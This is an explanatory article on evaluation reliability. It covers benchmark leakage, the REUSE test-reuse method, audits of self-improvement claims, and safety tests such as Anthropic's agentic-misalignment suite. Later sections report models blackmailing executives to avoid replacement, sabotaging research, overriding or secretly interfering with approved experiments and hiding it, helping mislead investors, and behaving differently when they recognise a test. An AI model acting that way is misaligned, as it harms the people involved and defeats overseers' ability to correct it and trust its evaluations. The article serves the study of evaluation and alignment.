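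If the finding holds, an audit with fresh questions becomes harder to interpret after reinforcement learning. The leak raises scores on both the benchmark and the fresh questions, so comparing them understates the leak's effect. The benchmark score is less misleading about what the model can do, but some of the improvement credited to the training method came from the leak.

PostTrainBench agents nearly always train models by imitation. At launch, only the Claude-based agents used reinforcement learning, and Opus 4.6 used it in 3% of its tasks. If a base model's pretraining data included GSM8K or HumanEval questions, an agent could follow every rule and still produce a model whose score is inflated by a few points. Since all agents start from the same four models, this would probably inflate the scores more than it would change the agents' ranking.

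### REUSE: a reply without a score

An honest agent with a clean base model still has the problem of a test that it consults again and again. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, call it a false promotion when a self-improving system adopts a change that doesn't really help. They trace false promotions to three sources:

- The agent tries several changes in a round and keeps the best, which was probably lucky.
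- It repeats this for many rounds, so that even a careful test will eventually make a mistake.
- It designs later changes in response to earlier results, so the changes themselves start to fit the quirks of the test.

Standard corrections for multiple testing account for luck within and across rounds, but not for the third source, adaptive overfitting, which also threatens hidden test sets.

The REUSE method limits what the agent learns about the test data. The agent can use its own development data however it likes, but the evaluator keeps a separate test set. In each round, the agent submits up to K candidates, and the evaluator tells it only which one, if any, replaces the current system. REUSE publishes no scores, whereas the Ladder published the score of each new record.

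The replies still reveal something about the test but, as with the Ladder, the evaluator can count the possible series of replies. If the agent's starting system, development data and random choices are fixed, its candidates in round 10 depend on the test only through the previous nine replies. Without looking at the test questions, one could in principle list every possible series of nine replies and the candidates each would lead to. The list then contains only ordinary comparisons between two systems that nobody fitted to the test. The evaluator only needs to count these comparisons and divide the permitted risk of error among them.

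For each comparison, REUSE uses a sign test. It ignores the tasks on which the candidate and the current system both succeed or both fail. If they differ on M tasks and the candidate wins n₊ of them, the test asks how often a fair coin would do as well:

P(at least n₊ heads in M tosses).

The candidate passes if this probability is small enough. How small depends on the round t and the number m of promotions so far. With a total error risk of α for the whole run, each comparison gets

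δ = α × 1/(t(t + 1)) × 1/((m + 1)(m + 2)) ÷ (C(t − 1, m) × K^(m+1)).

The two fractions spread the risk over rounds and over numbers of promotions, and each sums to 1 across all possible rounds or numbers of promotions, respectively. C(t − 1, m) is the number of ways to choose which earlier rounds had promotions. The powers of K count the possible winners in those rounds and the possible candidates now under test.

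Take α = 5%, eight candidates per round, and round 10 after one promotion. That promotion could have happened in any of nine rounds and gone to any of eight candidates, which makes 72 histories. Each leads to eight new candidates, so there are 576 possible comparisons, and

δ = 0.05 × 1/110 × 1/6 ÷ 576 ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻⁷.

REUSE divides this risk between the sign test and a lower bound on the size of the improvement. With an equal split, the candidate must achieve a result that a fair coin would match less than once in 15 million attempts. If the two systems differ on 100 tasks, the candidate must win at least 77 of them.

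An ordinary test at the 5% level would require 59 wins out of 100 disagreements. REUSE requires 67 in the first round and 89 in round 100 after three promotions. On a test of 2,000 tasks, 77 wins and 23 losses is a gain of 2.7 percentage points, so REUSE will reject many smaller improvements that are real. With 10,000 tasks and the same rate of disagreement, a gain of just over one point would be enough.

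In return, there is at least a 95% chance that every promotion in the run is a real improvement, however the agent responds to the replies. The evaluator can also add up the lower bounds to get a minimum that the total improvement should reach. Like the Ladder's guarantee, this one doesn't cover narrowing.

### Two hundred rounds on a forest dataset

Sun and colleagues tried REUSE on Covertype, a table of map data used to predict the type of forest on a plot of land. In each round, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter language model, proposed up to eight changes to a conventional machine-learning program, such as different settings or columns. The researchers did 30 runs with a 2,000-item test and 30 with a 10,000-item test, each lasting 200 rounds. They used another 50,000 items, which no method could use, for the audit.

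The table compares REUSE with four other rules. "Best of round" adopts whichever candidate gains most on the test. "Elite" keeps a population of good versions and builds on them. The other two rules use a significance test. One tests every candidate at the 5% level, and the other (Bonferroni) divides the 5% equally among all 1,600 possible comparisons. Gains are in percentage points on the audit, and false promotions are totals over 30 runs.

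| Rule | Gain, 2,000 items | Promotions per run | False | Gain, 10,000 items | Promotions per run | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of round | 7.04 | 13.0 | 75 | 7.19 | 14.2 | 71 |
| Elite | 6.72 | 14.3 | 89 | 6.85 | 13.7 | 59 |
| 5% per candidate | 6.45 | 6.4 | 4 | 7.23 | 8.1 | 3 |
| Bonferroni | 2.35 | 1.3 | 0 | 6.90 | 6.5 | 0 |
| REUSE | 7.02 | 3.2 | 0 | 7.19 | 5.9 | 0 |

With the smaller test, 20.7% of Elite's promotions were false. REUSE made none in either set of runs.

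However, the false promotions did surprisingly little damage. The simplest rule adopted a useless or harmful change about one time in five, yet finished with the same gain as REUSE. Its test score overstated the final gain by only 0.43 points, compared with 0.05 for REUSE. Much as on Kaggle, selecting on the reused test still led to real improvement. The advantage of REUSE here was that one could trust each step, which matters more when a bad change does serious harm or is hard to reverse.

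It's also unclear why REUSE did so much better than Bonferroni on the smaller test. With eight candidates per round, REUSE's threshold is stricter than Bonferroni's from the first promotion onwards, so how they divide the error risk can't fully explain the difference. Perhaps REUSE's candidates were better by the time they reached the test. REUSE allows the agent to first choose one candidate using its development data, which also removes the penalty for testing eight.

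Covertype is very different from training a language model. The task is a single yes-or-no prediction from a table, test items are plentiful and easy to obtain, and the proposing model was small and could change at most two parts of the program at a time. The mathematical guarantee doesn't depend on these conditions, but the method's usefulness does. AIME 2025 has 30 problems. To be promoted in round 10, after one earlier promotion, a new model would have to solve at least 24 problems that the current model fails, and fail none that the current model solves. The official models in PostTrainBench solve about nine in total.

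REUSE also requires a test set that is independent of everything the agent starts with. A public benchmark doesn't meet this condition if its questions were in the pretraining text of the base model or the agent. PostTrainBench would also break the other condition, because its agents see scores and can read the questions.

### How many studies keep a separate audit

*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) examines how researchers support claims of recursive self-improvement, in which a system's improvements help it make further ones. Chen, Zhu and Zheng selected 114 studies from a systematic search of preprints and finalized the set in October 2026. In 90 of these studies, the researchers described their own systems as recursively self-improving.

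Of the 90 studies, 90% reported some evaluation beyond the tasks used during development, including studies where the separation was partial or unclear. Only 60%, or about 54 studies, tested the final system on tasks that had not been used to select anything. The true share may be lower, since it was 45% in a random sample that a person coded independently.

Chen and colleagues define an audit as needing both a separate set of tasks and a grader free of the errors of whatever judged the system during development. They cite a study in which a model's own judge accepted more and more of its answers, while the share of correct answers, measured against a hidden key, didn't change.

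A single run that ends well may have been lucky, but even fewer studies (22%) audited two or more complete runs of the process. In the sample coded by a person, the share was 14%. These figures count only what the papers report, so some researchers may have run checks that they left out.

The boldest claim is that a system has become better at improving systems. One can test this by giving the earlier and later versions of the improving agent the same model and the same budget, then auditing what each produces. Of the 26 studies that made the claim, 23 offered some related comparison, but only four ran this test.

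## Safety tests whose scenarios enter training

Safety tests are harder to replace than coding benchmarks. When an agent spoils a coding benchmark by training on its questions, an auditor can write new programming problems and run the answers. *Investigating models for misalignment*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, distinguishes tests of ability, which have to show what a model can do, from tests of alignment, which have to show whether it will misbehave when it gets the chance.

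Evaluators don't want to wait for a model to blackmail a real person, so they invent a few situations in which it could and infer how it would behave in situations they haven't staged. If a developer trains the model on similar scenarios, good behavior in the test may show only that the model has learned how to act in that kind of scenario. Such narrowing is harder to notice than narrowing in mathematics, where a narrowly trained model soon gets a user's problem wrong. A gap in a model's conduct can stay hidden until the model has an opportunity to do serious harm.

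### Blackmail at a fictional company

Anthropic, which develops Claude, published the main example in 2025. According to beSpacific's summary, *Agentic Misalignment*, the study placed 16 models from several developers in fictional companies, where they could read sensitive information and send emails on their own. Each model started with a harmless business goal, then faced replacement by a newer model or a conflict between its goal and the company's new direction. In the best-known scenario, the emails also revealed that the executive responsible for shutting the model down was having an affair.

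Leading models chose blackmail in 65% to 96% of runs, according to VentureBeat's *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate against executives*. These rates are weak evidence about ordinary use, because the test made models choose between causing harm and failing. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* explains that the researchers deliberately closed off every ethical way for the model to reach its goal, and that models preferred ethical ways when they had them. Anthropic later added scenarios in which a model could sabotage a competing AI's research or frame a user for a crime.

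### Training on scenarios like the test

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe in *Teaching Claude Why* how Anthropic tried to remove the behavior. They think it arose because the Claude 4 models' safety training had consisted almost entirely of chat. In their view, a model acting as an agent with tools and an inbox of dramatic emails was in an unfamiliar situation, so it fell back on what it had learned about AIs from pretraining text, including science fiction.

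The researchers first had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios with the same structure as the test, called honeypots, in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. They collected responses, kept about 10,000 in which the AI did not take the unethical option, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on them. The rate of misaligned actions, averaged over the blackmail, sabotage and framing tests, fell only from 22% to 15%.

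Improving the answers helped much more. The team generated new responses with extra instructions, such as to be transparent and respect established rules, then deleted the instructions before training. The new answers explained why the AI should not cheat, whereas many of the earlier ones had ignored the opportunity to cheat. Training on the best set reduced the rate to about 3%, and using nearly three times as much data reduced it to about 1%.

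A later dataset, "difficult advice", was much less like the test. In it, a user faces the ethical dilemma and the AI only gives advice, in an ordinary chat with no tools. Three million tokens of this data worked as well as 85 million tokens of honeypots.

| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misaligned actions on the honeypot tests |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | | 22% |
| Honeypots, AI declines the bait | 30 million | 15% |
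| Honeypots, AI also gives its reasons | about 29 million | about 3% |
| The same, scaled up | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Difficult advice | 3 million | about 1% |

Kutasov and colleagues also used a held-out automated alignment assessment, in which one model plays the users and tools in many simulated situations and a model grades the behavior. Honeypot training did not reduce misalignment on this assessment, and the model trained on difficult advice performed best on its overall measure of misaligned behavior. Both models had scored about 1% on the honeypots, so a developer who looked only at those scores would have had no reason to prefer one over the other.

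### What made the advice data work

The two datasets differed in how the team wrote them as well as in how closely they resembled the test, so the results don't establish that training data should simply be unlike the test. For the advice data, Claude reviewed each conversation alongside the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave, and rewrote the answer to fit. Without that rewriting, the advice data reduced the honeypot rate only to 19%. Kutasov and colleagues describe no such step for the honeypot answers. A fairer comparison would rewrite the honeypot answers in the same way and then run the held-out assessment.

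Other experiments support the claim that training on material unlike the test scenarios can help. In one series, training on documents about the constitution, together with fictional stories about admirable AIs, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. Adding tool descriptions to ordinary chat exercises also helped, even though the model didn't need the tools.

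The honeypot tests still influenced all this work. The team tried many versions of its datasets and judged them largely by their honeypot scores, so it was selecting training data by those scores even when the data looked nothing like the test. The same thing happened with web filters that never contained a benchmark question. Luck in choosing among the versions can't explain a drop from 22% to 1%, but the team was looking for a low score, so the held-out assessment is better evidence. Even that assessment is only partly independent, because Anthropic revises its safety training in response to what its alignment audits find.

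### Two failures in 52,000 prompts

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 are the only released models that Anthropic trained on honeypots like these. Anthropic reported the results in system cards, the documents developers publish alongside new models. According to the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, Sonnet 4.5 took deceptive actions on two of about 52,000 prompts.

Those prompts were variations on three core scenarios. Had they been a random sample of the situations a model will meet, we could be 95% confident that it misbehaves less than once in 8,000. Running more variations makes the rate for those three scenarios more precise but doesn't show how the model behaves in others. Kutasov and colleagues report that Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. The two models differ in other ways too, so the honeypots may not account for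 the whole difference.

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter public version of the research, reports perfect scores on the test for Claude models since Haiku 4.5. At that model's release, the *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* had reported only an "almost perfect" rate, with a handful of possible failures. Anthropic declined to publish full results in the card because the model so often remarked that it was in a test.

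### Recognition as a second explanation

A model that behaves well in a staged scenario may be disposed to behave well, or it may have recognized that it was being tested and may act differently when nothing suggests a test.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the situations it takes to be real and never when it recognizes a test. In 100 test runs, it recognizes the test in 80 but mentions this in only 60. It misbehaves in about two of the other 20 runs, so its measured rate is 2%. An evaluator who discards the 60 runs in which it mentioned a test still gets only 5%, because the model silently recognized the test in 20 of the remaining 40. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk for researchers, points out that if 20% of runs show awareness of a test, it is unclear how far to trust the other 80%.

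Outside testers found that Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested much more often than earlier models. UK AISI reported that it did so in 16.6% of runs, compared with 3.5% for Sonnet 4. Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests for deception, found unambiguous mentions in 58%, up from 22% for Opus 4.1. Apollo observed no strategic deception in its tests but could not rule out that this was partly because the model recognized them as tests. Yet when UK AISI asked Sonnet 4.5 to distinguish tests from real use, it did no better than its predecessors. Earlier models seem to have already had this ability, and training may have made Sonnet 4.5 act on it more readily.

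To try to measure the effect, Anthropic looked for patterns in the model's internal activity associated with fiction or testing. For instance, the researchers compared the model's activity after "The following is a fictional scenario" with its activity after the same sentence about a real scenario. They then suppressed one pattern at a time and reran the tests.

| Test | Runs that mentioned a test | Misaligned actions | Misaligned actions with a pattern suppressed |
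|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots similar to training data | over 80% | 0% | 0% to 9% |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Suppressing randomly chosen patterns produced no misaligned actions on the honeypots, so general disruption is an unlikely explanation there. Recognition apparently accounted for part of the good score, but not all of it, since Sonnet 4 had misbehaved on over 40% of the research-sabotage prompts. The rates are closer on the honeypots, at 11% for Sonnet 4 and at most 9% for Sonnet 4.5 under suppression. With 100 prompts, a two-point difference is well within the noise, but 9% is the worst result among 14 suppressed patterns, so it is probably somewhat too high.

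A model that recognizes a test can also get a misleadingly bad score. Anthropic acknowledges that earlier models may have noticed that a scenario was fictional and "played along". If so, some of the blackmail in 2025 was closer to storytelling, and the test overstated both the original problem and the later improvement.

### The same problem at other developers

The research talk *Can you just train models not to scheme?* reports that training reduced scheming, or covertly working against instructions, thirtyfold in OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, while the models became more aware of their situation. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes work in which removing awareness of the test increased covert harmful behavior and adding it reduced such behavior. OpenAI uses the broader term "metagaming" for reasoning about oversight or feedback outside the scenario, and warns that models may stop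 expressing it legibly in their written reasoning. Training a model to stop mentioning tests could therefore hide its awareness of them without removing it.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites Google and Anthropic for observations of proprietary models recognizing tests. It also describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often remarked that it was being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared 37 open models on several measures of test recognition and found that only one of 15 correlations between the measures was significant, so a low score on one measure is weak evidence that a model doesn't recognize tests in some other way.

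### Taking the scenarios out again

For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic removed honeypot-like scenarios from training and relied on material such as difficult advice, so the agentic misalignment suite became a held-out test. Early in training, the model mentioned tests less often than Sonnet 4.5 had, but by the end it did so about as often. Anthropic suspects that the model had learned to consider the possible motives behind a user's prompt, including testing.

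Suppressing Opus 4.5's recognition that it was being tested increased misaligned behavior only slightly, and only in a few settings. Anthropic concludes that this recognition influenced Opus 4.5 less than Sonnet 4.5, but notes that it used different methods on the two models. It nevertheless stopped using the test suite as its main evidence on this risk. Keeping a test out of training prevents a model from practicing on it directly, but the model can still learn what tests look like from other material.

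Test recognition has remained a concern in later models. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests significantly more often than earlier models, with only modest effects on its behavior so far. It also found what it calls "concerning hints" in Claude Opus 4.8. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the blogger thezvi reports that Anthropic responded with internal pilot use and simulated environments that the company believes the model couldn't distinguish from real ones. He doubts that this counts as mitigation.

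### Training on failures and still having a test

A developer who knows that its model blackmails people in some situation ought to fix it, even if the fix makes a test less useful. Kutasov and colleagues think training directly on a fault is sensible when the fault is narrow, such as a specific trick that gets past a model's safeguards. They object to doing this for blackmail because they see the blackmail as a symptom of a broader problem. Direct training can remove the symptom and also the developer's means of detecting the rest of the problem.

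A safety test can still reveal problems after its scenarios enter training. If a model fails scenarios it has practiced, something has gone wrong, though we learn much less when it passes. Anthropic ran the suite on Haiku 4.5 because a bad result would have been alarming, but it didn't trust the good result as an assurance of safety.

Developers can train against a failure and still audit for it if they keep separate scenarios for each. They can train on some of the scenarios that reveal the failure, or preferably on different material that addresses its cause, and keep the audit scenarios away from anyone who chooses the training data. The audit scenarios also need a different setting and a different temptation from anything used in training. For example, if the training data involves a company with a compromised executive, another such company would be too similar. Once a failed audit leads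 to retraining, the next version of the model needs new audit scenarios.

### New scenarios by some of the same people

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for failures in new situations. In one, an AI agent at a fictional laboratory objects to an experiment that its managers have approved. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and concealed what it had done in 11 of them. No Claude model interfered secretly, but Opus 4.6 openly overrode the team in 13 of 20 runs and Opus 4.5 did so in 8.

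This is partly encouraging for Claude. The Claude models stayed open about their actions in a scenario unlike the blackmail test, but some still acted without authorization, a fault that a blackmail rate of zero could not reveal. In a second scenario, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 helped a company founder mislead investors about a suspicious payment, although it refused to send the misleading notice in a neighboring run.

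The rates are rough, since even a model with no failures in 20 runs could have a true failure rate of up to about 16%. The researchers also searched for scenarios that produced failures, refining the laboratory one mainly against Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so they warn against using the results to rank models. Recognizing a test evidently doesn't always make a model behave better, since Gemini secretly interfered in seven of the 12 runs where it mentioned a possible test and in four of the eight where it didn't.

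The new scenarios are also less independent than they look. Samuel Bowman of Anthropic co-wrote both this study and *Teaching Claude Why*, and Aengus Lynch led the original blackmail research. UK AISI built its tests of Sonnet 4.5 on Anthropic's auditing tool and agentic misalignment scenario. In the automated audit of Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 both ran the simulated situations and graded the results.

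People who know a model's weaknesses are well placed to write hard safety tests for it. But if they also write the training scenarios, even in good faith, a danger that hasn't occurred to them will be missing from both. Outside evaluators help most when they bring their own scenarios and graders and don't pass the scenarios back to the developer for training.

Anthropic accepts that its auditing can't rule out situations in which Claude would take catastrophic action on its own. For Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents involving models' behavior in cybersecurity evaluations, which developers run mainly to measure hacking ability.
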